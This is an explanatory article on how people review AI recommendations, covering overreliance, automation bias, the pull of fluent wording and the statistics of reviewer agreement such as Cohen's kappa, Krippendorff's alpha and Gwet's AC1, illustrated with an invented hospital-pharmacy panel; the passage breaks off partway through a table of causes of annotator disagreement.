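# Human review of AI recommendations: disagreement, overreliance and the effect of fluent wording

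## How people review AI recommendations

In human review of AI recommendations, a person judges what an AI system proposes, such as a diagnosis, a translation, a reply to a customer or a decision on a benefit claim. Researchers collect these judgments to evaluate systems, and developers collect them to train systems. Many hospitals, banks and public offices want a human judgment before anyone acts on a proposal. The reviewer may be a specialist, a professional reviewing proposals during their working day, or a crowd worker who is paid small amounts for short online tasks.

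Human review is useful only if reviewers judge correct recommendations differently from wrong ones. Several problems make this harder. Reviewers disagree with each other about the same item, and they accept wrong recommendations, which researchers call overreliance. They are also influenced by how well a recommendation is written when they should be judging whether the evidence supports it.

### The tasks, and what the verdicts are for

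In the simplest task, the reviewer accepts or rejects a recommendation. Workplaces use this form because somebody has to decide the case. Experiments on reliance use it too, where reliance means that a person's decision follows the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude toward the system. A clerk may distrust a program and still have to use it. They define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice.

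Developers of language models often use a preference test, in which a reviewer sees two or more outputs for the same request and picks the best one or ranks them all. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI asked its annotators to rank outputs from best to worst. Anthropic asked about helpfulness and harm, and defended its vague guidance as leaving room for varied preferences. These judgments are relative, so a wrong answer can still rank first if the others are worse. The record also doesn't show why the reviewer chose it.

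On a rating scale, people give a number, typically from 1 to 5. The best-known type is the Likert scale, which people use to mark how far they agree with a statement such as "this summary is complete". Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that about half of human evaluations of generated text use Likert scales. Of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 used the scale to judge whether answers were factually correct and complete. The scale is an odd choice for this purpose, because a rating records an overall impression and a factual error may be in a single clause.

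Error marking avoids this by having the reviewer label each fault in the text. Translation researchers have a catalogue of faults for this purpose, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, which arranges more than 100 types of error in a hierarchy. A related method for summaries splits a reference text into single facts, and the reviewer counts how many of them the AI's summary contains. Elangovan and colleagues expect this count to be more consistent than a 1-to-5 rating of completeness, though they concede that some qualities, such as coherence, are lost when a text is split up.

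The effect of a mistaken verdict depends on how the verdict is used. When researchers score a system, they average over many verdicts, so random slips partly cancel out, but a bias that all the reviewers share does not. In training, the system can learn that bias. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, the developer fits a model to predict which outputs reviewers prefer, then adjusts the system to produce outputs that the model rates highly. The system therefore learns whatever the reviewers reward. Saphra and colleagues argue that annotators who give a single overall preference put fluency ahead of factual accuracy, and that systems trained on their answers come to do the same. They also note how easily researchers use the same measure to train and test a system. The test would then miss any fault the reviewers share. When people approve recommendations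 at work, there is no averaging, because each verdict settles a single case, such as a patient's prescription or a family's claim.

### A panel and 100 recommendations

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A hospital pharmacy has an AI system that reads patients' records and recommends changes to their prescriptions. A panel of pharmacists accepts or rejects each of 100 recommendations. Of these, 80 are sound, meaning right, and 20 are unsound, but the pharmacists don't know which. Half of the sound recommendations and half of the unsound ones are written as clipped notes, and the rest as polished prose.

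| | Plain wording | Polished wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Unsound | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The *support* for an AI recommendation is the evidence and reasoning that bear on whether it is right. If an AI recommends halving the dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys clear it slowly, the support is the blood test, the dosing guideline and the reasoning that connects them. The recommendation might be worded plainly, as "Kidney function low, halve dose," or give the same facts in three smooth sentences. If the blood test turns out to be fourteen months old and last week's test was normal, the recommendation has lost its support, but the polished version reads as well as before.

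*Fluent wording* is a property of the text, and a reader who knows no pharmacology can recognise it. Support is a relation between the recommendation and the patient's record, so nobody can judge it from the prose alone. *Persuasiveness* is the degree to which a text moves readers toward its conclusion, right or wrong. An experimenter could measure it by asking the pharmacists for their decision before and after they read the recommendation. It is fine for a recommendation to persuade because its support is good, but it is a problem if one with poor support persuades just as well.

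In this panel, one in five recommendations is unsound in either style, so the wording doesn't help reviewers tell which ones are sound. Outside the panel, a clear, well-organised note from a human colleague may be a fair sign that the writer understood the case, and a reviewer can reasonably give it some weight. But current language models write fluently by default, whether or not the content is right, so giving weight to clear writing probably serves reviewers worse with models than with people.

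### Where reference answers come from

To classify 20 of the recommendations as unsound, researchers need a reference answer, which is the verdict they treat as correct. It can come from several sources. Some questions have an answer that anyone can check, such as whether 99 is the largest two-digit number. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the truth because they built the situation. Sometimes later events settle the matter. Often researchers rely on experts, who in the pharmacy might be three senior pharmacists studying each full record without customers waiting. Researchers can also use items with known answers to screen out unqualified reviewers beforehand.

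Reference answers can be wrong. Elangovan and colleagues cite a finding that over 75% of the reference summaries in XSum, a widely used collection of news articles and summaries, contain claims that the articles do not support. A reviewer who compares an AI summary with one of these may mark the AI down for a correct summary. Crowd workers can also be unreliable judges. Saphra and colleagues point to translation research in which crowd workers agreed with experts so poorly that automatic metrics did better. A study that treats the majority vote of crowd workers as the correct answer may therefore measure little more than agreement with the crowd.

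Other tasks have no reference answer. "How good is this story?" is one, and so are many questions on ethics or politics, where reviewers differ because they hold different opinions and not because some of them have slipped. Even a plain ranking can fail to exist. Organisers of machine translation competitions once turned to human judges as their most reliable way to choose a winner, and critics found that the pairwise verdicts often did not add up to a consistent order. (With three systems, that happens when judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.)

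Where no reference answer exists, no recommendation is sound or unsound, so overreliance has no meaning. A researcher can still report how far reviewers agree and what they prefer, but not how often they were misled. Saphra and colleagues recommend instead measuring what people manage to do with an output, such as how many edits a translator has to make to a draft, or whether readers can answer comprehension questions after reading a translation.

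### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel judgments of the same items agree. Validity is how well the judgments measure what they are meant to measure.

Two pharmacists on the panel who accept every polished recommendation and reject every plain one would agree with each other on all 100 items and give the same verdicts next week, so their reliability would be perfect. But their verdicts would match the reference answers on only 50 items, the 40 sound polished recommendations and the 10 unsound plain ones, which is no better than flipping a coin would do on average. Raw accuracy also overstates how well a careless reviewer performs whenever most recommendations are sound. A third pharmacist who accepts everything without reading it would get 80 items right but catch none of the 20 errors that the panel exists to catch.

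Low reliability limits validity, at least where a reference answer exists, although high reliability does not prove it. Suppose a pharmacist screens the 100 recommendations twice and changes her verdict on 20 of them. One of her two verdicts on each of those 20 must be wrong, so at least 20 of her 200 verdicts are wrong and her accuracy over the two rounds cannot exceed 90%. Such changes are common. Elangovan and colleagues cite work on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Ratings at the extremes were more stable than those in the middle, which suggests that verdicts on mediocre outputs are the least reliable.

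Validity also depends on what the study set out to measure. In an older experiment that Elangovan and colleagues recount, people preferred a two-level menu to a one-level menu, although the one-level menu was much faster to use and led to fewer errors. Their answers may have been a valid measure of what they liked, but they were misleading as a measure of usefulness. A preference test of two AI assistants could likewise favor the less useful one.

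### Where the concerns arose

Researchers worried about agreement between human judges long before AI evaluation existed. Content analysts, who sort newspaper articles or interview transcripts into categories, had to show that a second coder would sort the same material in the same way. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, had a similar problem with examiners and test scores, and they gave the distinction between reliability and validity its standard form. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, two coefficients that correct agreement for chance, came from these fields.

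The concern about wording comes from psychology experiments on judgment, which found that people more readily believe statements that are easy to take in. Elangovan and colleagues complain that evaluators of language models have largely ignored this effect when using rating scales to judge factual correctness.

Aviation researchers were the first to describe *automation bias*, a form of overreliance in which people tend to take a machine's output as correct and neglect contrary information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary signs.

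In her first experiment, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator, tracking a target, watching gauges and reporting waypoints through 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that conflicted with the other instruments. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

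The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it, so a tool can be worth having even if it induces new errors. They also estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82% when it was actually 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors very well. These were undergraduates earning course credit, though, and pilots with years of training might behave differently.

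Clinical research took up the term when computers began to advise doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were only presented as coming from an AI product, so the figures show how doctors respond to advice with that label, not the error rate of any real clinic. Heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure, all common on a busy ward, make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause. People miss what an alerting system misses for various reasons, some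 of which training cannot eliminate.

The term "automation bias" has since entered European law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Under the July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I.

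## Measuring agreement between reviewers

The simplest measure for comparing the reliability of two panels is raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. If two pharmacists from the hospital panel both accept 85 of 100 recommendations, both reject 5 and split on the remaining 10, their raw agreement is 0.90.

That figure flatters them, because people who accept nearly everything will often agree, whatever they know about pharmacy. Two people who each accepted nine recommendations in ten at random, without reading any, would both accept about 81 of the 100 and both reject about 1. Their raw agreement would already be 0.82. Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove this part, and most of them have the same form:

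$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement chance would produce. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Statisticians disagree about how to calculate $P_e$, and the choice of method sometimes affects the coefficient more than the reviewers' decisions do.

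### Cohen's kappa and one-sided verdicts

Cohen's kappa (κ) dates from 1960 and suits two reviewers who sort the same items into unordered categories, known as nominal data. It takes $P_e$ from each reviewer's own habits. If one reviewer accepts a share $p_1$ of the items and the other a share $p_2$, then

$$P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

If the pharmacists' 10 splits fall five each way, each of them accepts 90 items. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. In a second batch with more doubtful recommendations, they both accept 45, both reject 45 and again split on 10. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but kappa is now 0.80. The last two rows of the table are for Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient discussed below.

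| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| Split | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The rejections show why. In the first batch, each pharmacist rejects 10 items, but only 5 of these are the same. When one pharmacist rejects a recommendation, the other also rejects it 50% of the time, compared with 10% of the time overall. That increase is 40 of the 90 percentage points between the base rate and 100%, which gives a kappa of 40/90, or 0.44. In the second batch, they share 45 of 50 rejections, so the rate rises from 50% to 90%, which gives a kappa of 40/50, or 0.80. (This shortcut works for two categories when both reviewers have the same acceptance rate.) The low kappa in the first batch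 therefore reflects a real pattern in which the pharmacists mostly agree about what to accept but agree much less about what to reject.

But kappa can also fall when the reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose two reviewers are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent. If half the recommendations are unsound, their kappa is 0.96. If only one in a hundred is unsound, it drops to 0.49, because each reviewer's false alarms are now about as common as the unsound recommendations. This is the prevalence problem, sometimes called the kappa paradox. It makes kappas from two studies hard to compare unless the proportion of unsound recommendations was similar.

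### More reviewers, missing verdicts and ordered scales

Scott's pi (π) is an older coefficient with the same form as kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives both formulas. Kappa allows the two reviewers to have different acceptance rates, while pi assumes they share one rate, estimated as the average of the two.

Fleiss' kappa extends this pooled approach to three or more reviewers. For each item it takes the share of reviewer pairs that agree. With $n$ reviewers, of whom $n_{ij}$ put item $i$ in category $j$, the share is

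$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

If two of three reviewers accept a recommendation and one rejects it, one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. $P_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items, and $P_e$ is the sum of the squared overall category shares. Every item needs the same number of verdicts. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, uses the same letter for the number of reviewers and the number of items in its formula, so it is best not to copy the formula from there.

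Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected between verdicts drawn at random from the full set. For nominal data, the disagreement between two verdicts is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For ratings on a numerical scale, the researcher can use the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing verdicts, which is useful in crowd work, where each worker sees only some of the items.

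James states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two reviewers, nominal data and no missing verdicts. This is a mistake. Alpha pools both reviewers' verdicts to work out chance, as Scott's pi does, and differs from pi only by a small correction for sample size. For $N$ items,

$$\alpha = \pi + \frac{1 - \pi}{2N}$$

In the first batch above, kappa and pi are both 0.444 and alpha is 0.447, so the error would have almost no effect there. It has a larger effect when one reviewer is much stricter than the other. Suppose a lenient pharmacist accepts 80 of 100 items and a strict one accepts 40 of those 80. They agree on 60 items. Cohen's kappa is 0.29, but pi and alpha are both 0.17.

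For the same raw agreement, kappa is higher when two reviewers have different acceptance rates, because they would agree less often by chance. This seems undesirable in many review settings. If any pharmacist on shift may get a given case, a difference in strictness means that the patient's treatment depends on who reviews it. Pi and alpha are better choices there because they give a lower score when reviewers differ in strictness.

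Weighted kappa is for two reviewers using an ordered scale, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. If $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first reviewer rates $i$ and the second rates $j$, and $e_{ij}$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 0 when two ratings match and grows with the distance between them. On a 1-to-5 scale, a one-point gap counts a quarter as much as the largest possible gap under linear weights, and a sixteenth as much under quadratic weights. Small gaps therefore count almost as agreement under quadratic weights, which is reasonable for a broad scale but less so when nearly all the ratings are 4s and 5s.

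None of these coefficients fits error marking well, because the reviewers decide how many items there are. A common substitute is the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks the two reviewers made. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two tax law experts list the legal issues in 20 Italian court judgments. One found 47 issues and the other found 37, all of which the first had also listed, giving an F1 of 88.1%. F1 does not correct for chance agreement.

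### Two ideas of chance

Gwet's AC1 is the best-known attempt to escape the prevalence problem. It keeps the general form but calculates chance agreement as

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_k \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of categories and $\pi_k$ is the average share of verdicts in category $k$. For accept-or-reject verdicts this is simply 2π(1 − π), with π now standing for the average acceptance rate. In the first batch it comes to 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.88. With two categories, AC1's chance term and that of Scott's pi always add up to 1, so the more one-sided the verdicts, the further apart they are.

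The formula rests on a different account of guessing. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that Gwet blames the paradox on how kappa calculates expected agreement. Kappa treats every verdict as a possible random draw from the reviewer's usual mix of verdicts. In Gwet's account, reviewers guess only on some hard items, and when they do, every category is equally likely. If 95% of all verdicts are "accept", there cannot have been much guessing of this kind, so little of the agreement is due to chance.

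When only one recommendation in a hundred is unsound, the two reviewers who are right 99% of the time have an AC1 of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.49. AC1 seems to describe them more fairly.

AC1 works badly for reviewers who don't read the recommendations. The two people who accept nine recommendations in ten at random have a kappa of 0, as they should, but an AC1 of 0.78. The pharmacist who accepts all 100 recommendations unread and a careful colleague who accepts 90 also have a kappa of 0, but their AC1 is 0.89. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also points out that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5, even if some of the reviewers classify at random.

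Whether kappa or AC1 is better depends on why one is measuring agreement. Raw agreement shows how often a second reviewer would have reached the same decision, and AC1 is close to it when most verdicts are the same. Kappa is better for checking whether reviewers pick out the same faulty items. Human review of AI recommendations usually exists to catch a minority of errors, so a measure should not give high scores to reviewers who agree only because they accept everything. Kappa's notion of chance therefore seems safer, though kappa rests on very few items when rejections are rare. Researchers could avoid much of the dispute by publishing the counts of joint acceptances, joint rejections and splits, from which readers can calculate either coefficient.

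### The same problem in recent studies

In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), pairs of researchers checked labels and summaries that a Gemini model had produced for Reddit posts about AI harms, and marked each as correct or incorrect. They mostly chose "correct". In some samples kappa was exactly 0.000 because one reviewer had given the same verdict throughout. If one reviewer accepts everything, the raw agreement and $P_e$ both equal the other's acceptance rate, so the formula gives a kappa of zero.

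Rowe and colleagues treat the low kappas as an artefact and rely on raw agreement and AC1, which stayed high. They may be right, since nearly all the labels in those samples could have been correct. But when a reviewer gives the same answer every time, neither their answers nor a high AC1 provides evidence about whether they would have noticed a wrong label.

In Piccioli and colleagues' legal study, the two experts also rated an AI system's output from 1 to 5 on 28 legal issues. Their ratings for the form of the summaries (coherence, readability and terminology) matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. But weighted kappa was −0.11, while Gwet's AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, was 0.98.

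The published averages are enough to reconstruct the ratings. Both experts gave a 5 on 22 issues. On four issues the first expert gave a 4 and the second a 5, and on two the reverse. They never both gave a 4, so each time one of them saw a fault, the other saw none, and a low kappa is partly justified. But with so few 4s, chance alone would produce only about 0.3 joint 4s in 28 issues, so the low kappa isn't evidence that the experts judge in opposite ways. The data are too one-sided to show whether they recognise the same faults in form, and a reader couldn't tell that from either −0.11 or 0.98.

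Piccioli and colleagues argue for AC2 over kappa, which they say becomes unstable when almost every item gets the same rating. Kappa did not have this problem on qualities where the ratings varied more. It was 0.74 for legal language, with quadratic weights. For how well the system had judged the generality of an issue, it was 0.48, even though exact agreement was the lowest in the study, at 64.3%. By contrast, both experts gave a 5 for every outcome the system extracted. AC2 is then 1.00, but kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

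The third example, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), is a study from the AI company Cohere in which 46 hired graders judged documents that AI ranking programs had placed among their top five results for a search. The graders answered four questions about each document. The last asked whether the document fully resolved the searcher's need, and they said yes only 11.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa on this question was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

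Working backwards from either coefficient gives the same raw agreement, about 88%. The coefficients differ because chance agreement is about 79% under kappa and about 21% under AC1. The same figures imply that when one grader called a document complete, a second grader agreed slightly less than half the time, but when one answered "no", the second agreed about 93% of the time. The low agreement on complete documents matters to a developer who wants to find them, and it isn't visible in an AC1 of 0.846.

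### Numerical ratings and the gain from averaging

For numerical ratings, many fields use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. In its simplest form,

$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The first number in the brackets refers to the design, of which James lists three. In design 1, different reviewers rate different items. In design 2, the same reviewers rate every item and stand for a larger population of reviewers. In design 3, the same reviewers also rate every item, but they are the only reviewers of interest, and the coefficient measures consistency. The second number shows whether the coefficient describes a single rating (1) or the average of $k$ ratings ($k$).

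The choice of ICC can matter a lot. If one reviewer rates four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, ICC(3,1) is 1 because the reviewers are perfectly consistent. ICC(2,1) is 0.77 because it counts the constant one-point gap as disagreement. An ordinary correlation would be 1, like ICC(3,1), so a correlation between reviewers doesn't show that they give the same scores.

| Coefficient | Suitable data | Reviewers | Treatment of chance |
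|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | Compared in pairs | None |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two, same items | Each reviewer's own rates |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Three or more, equal number per item | Pooled rates |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two, same items | Own rates, with near misses costing less |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or numbers, gaps allowed | Two or more | Pooled rates |
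| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Unordered (AC1) or ordered (AC2) categories | Two or more | Small when verdicts are one-sided |
| ICC | Numbers | Two or more | Compares variation between items with error |

Averaging several reviewers raises reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. Treat each rating as the item's underlying value plus an error, and suppose that reviewers' errors are independent and equally large. Averaging $k$ ratings leaves the variation between items alone and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

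$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/k}$$

Writing ρ for the reliability of a single rating and rearranging gives

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula can be checked against the Cohere study. The graders' answers to the four questions produced a grade from 0 to 4 for each document, and Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 and an ICC(1,1) of 0.572 for single grades. With three graders, the formula predicts a reliability of (3 × 0.572) / (1 + 2 × 0.572), or 0.800. For the panel averages, they report an ICC(1,*k*) of 0.802. The small difference is unsurprising because some documents received more than three grades. Schmidt and colleagues also split the panels at random, correlated the rankings from the two halves and used Spearman–Brown to adjust to the full panel size, which gave 0.773.

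So a study can have fairly unreliable graders and still produce fairly reliable scores. The gains from adding graders shrink quickly. If one grader's reliability is 0.572, two would reach 0.73 and three 0.80, but it would take seven to pass 0.90. The formula accounts only for independent errors, not for bias the graders share. Where one person approves each case, the relevant figure is the reliability of a single rating.

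### Confidence intervals and verbal labels

An agreement coefficient calculated from a sample of items is an estimate, and it is less precise when most verdicts are the same. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.16 to 0.73 for the first batch's kappa of 0.44, and about 0.68 to 0.92 for the second batch's kappa of 0.80. Both batches have 100 items, but the first has only 15 that any reviewer rejected. Researchers who expect few rejections need a much larger sample, or they need to deliberately add extra doubtful items and report that they did.

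Schmidt and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.571 from 7,080 grades, with a narrow interval of 0.535 to 0.604. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the coefficient for each one. They drew whole search queries instead of single grades because documents for the same query are not independent, and ignoring this usually makes an interval too narrow. When they dropped each grader in turn, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no one person was responsible for the result.

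Some papers give a p-value instead. As James points out, a p-value only tests whether agreement differs from chance and doesn't measure the precision of the estimate. A panel can also pass this test with agreement only slightly better than chance, which few people would consider good enough.

Most readers encounter these numbers with verbal labels, usually those of Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics*, they conceded that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline.

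In the worked example, raw agreement of 0.90 can be labelled "moderate" (kappa, first batch), "substantial" (kappa, second batch) or "almost perfect" (AC1, first batch). A confidence interval can also span more than one label. When Schmidt and colleagues used the grades to work out which of two result lists each grader preferred, Fleiss' kappa was 0.421, with an interval from 0.335 to 0.505, so the agreement could be "fair" or "moderate".

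Applying the labels to AC1 is harder still to defend. The overview *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of baby teeth, notes that AC1 is generally higher than kappa and has no thresholds of its own. Yet *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee implants, calls agreement excellent from 0.80 upward on either coefficient. When both coefficients share the same thresholds, a researcher who can choose between them after seeing the data can often choose which label the agreement receives.

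Other standards don't settle the matter. Schmidt and colleagues' 0.571 for single grades falls below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable, while their 0.802 for panel averages counts as "good" on a scale that medical researchers use for the ICC. James cites Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks and would rather compare a result with repetitions of the same task. This takes more work but compares like with like. The standard should also depend on how serious an error would be, since a kappa of 0.6 might be acceptable for sorting film reviews but alarming for prescriptions.

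### A reviewer's consistency with themselves

The same coefficients can measure how consistently a reviewer repeats their own verdicts. The researcher shows the same items twice and treats the two rounds as if they came from two reviewers. In the implant study, three readers went through the scans twice, and the researchers used both kappa and AC1 to compare the readings. If the rounds are close together, reviewers may remember their earlier answers, which inflates the result. If the rounds are very far apart, reviewers may have learned something that gives them good reason to change their minds.

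This check is worth the trouble because it helps to interpret disagreement between people. For numerical ratings with independent slips, the expected correlation between reviewers A and B cannot exceed a limit set by how well each correlates with themselves:

$$r_{AB} \le \sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}$$

Suppose two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.60. If each reviewer's ratings correlate at only 0.64 with their own earlier ratings, that inconsistency limits the correlation between the two reviewers to 0.64. They are already close to that limit, so their disagreement is mostly carelessness or wavering, and averaging repeated ratings would remove much of it. If each correlates at 0.95 with their own earlier ratings, wavering explains very little of the disagreement. The reviewers are consistently applying different standards, and asking them again will produce the same disagreement.

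## Why reviewers disagree

Asking reviewers the same question twice shows whether they disagree consistently or change their own answers, but it doesn't show why. Two pharmacists who always differ over the same recommendation may have understood the question differently, one may know more about kidneys, or they may weigh side effects differently. A pharmacist who changes her verdict may have misread the record the first time, or may never have had a view. A low kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes, which need different remedies.

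### Five causes and their tests

The simplest cause is a *slip*, a mistake by the reviewer's own standards, such as missing the word "not" or clicking the wrong button. To test for slips, a researcher can show the reviewer the item again next to the conflicting verdict. Someone who slipped will usually notice the mistake and correct it.

Reviewers may also be answering different questions because the rubric, the written guidance for judging, is unclear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply their reading consistently, so showing them the same items twice won't expose the problem. A better test is to ask reviewers what they thought they were judging, or to give half of them a clearer question and see whether that half agrees more.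 Missing facts about a case have a similar effect. If the record doesn't show whether a patient is on dialysis, each pharmacist has to assume one or the other.

Testing whether reviewers disagree because of unequal expertise requires items with reference answers. If expertise explains the disagreement, the highest-scoring reviewers should agree most with each other, and the others should move toward their answers after seeing the evidence.

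Some disagreements remain even when everyone has the same facts and definitions, because people hold different but defensible values. One pharmacist accepts a higher risk of falls to spare a patient pain, and another doesn't. If values are the cause, each should stick to their own verdict a month later and when the wording changes, and each should have reasons that the other understands but doesn't share.

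Finally, people answer questions even when they have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when he asked them the same political question at different times. These people had supplied an opinion because someone asked for one. Others build an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The signs are answers that change when the question is repeated or trivially reworded, and results that shift a lot when the researcher adds a "no view" option. Unlike someone who slipped, a reviewer with no settled view can't tell which of her two conflicting answers was the mistake.

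### Error or information

One view is that disagreement is error around a correct label. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) applies this view carefully. Five of its authors rated 900 test items for difficulty, with three raters per item, then discussed every item on which the ratings differed by two points or more until they reached a consensus. In their view, the meetings reduced individual biases and inconsistencies. Developers of training data usually choose methods that take less work, such as a majority vote. The first public release of HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings of AI replies, left out the samples with high disagreement, according to *Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025).

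In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption that each item has one correct answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) summarises their view that disagreement comes from ambiguous content, vague guidelines and differences between annotators. Disagreement is therefore evidence about all three, and a majority vote discards that evidence. Barbara Plank uses the term *human label variation*, which also covers items with more than one plausible answer and doesn't imply that somebody has made a mistake.

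The dose recommendation based on a fourteen-month-old blood test is a fair case for comparing the two positions on a factual question. Suppose seven of ten pharmacists accept it and three reject it. Last week's test was normal, so the recommendation is unsound and the seven are wrong. The first position is right that this isn't a clash of legitimate opinions. But its usual remedy, a majority vote, would approve the wrong dose, and the three rejections are the only sign in the data that the recommendation needs checking.

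In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one AI reply has 356 words while the other has 53. Which reply is better is a matter of taste. If seven of ten people prefer the short one, the other three haven't made an error, and training them to agree would only impose a house style. The first position still has some merit, though, because if a person picks the long reply on Monday and the short one on Tuesday and can't say why, her choices are weak evidence of her taste.

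Some questions fall between these cases because they look factual but have two good answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia only in 1963. A reviewer who knows this history may still mark either date as wrong.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first fits disagreement caused by slips and gaps in expertise, while the second fits disagreement caused by differences in values and unclear questions. The practical question is how much of the disagreement in real data comes from each cause.

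### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied two collections of preference data. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each of two replies a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference as a preference. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two replies directly. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, 24% of the 12,000 pairs diverged, as did about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs.

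The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each collection. Some pairs had several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
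| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
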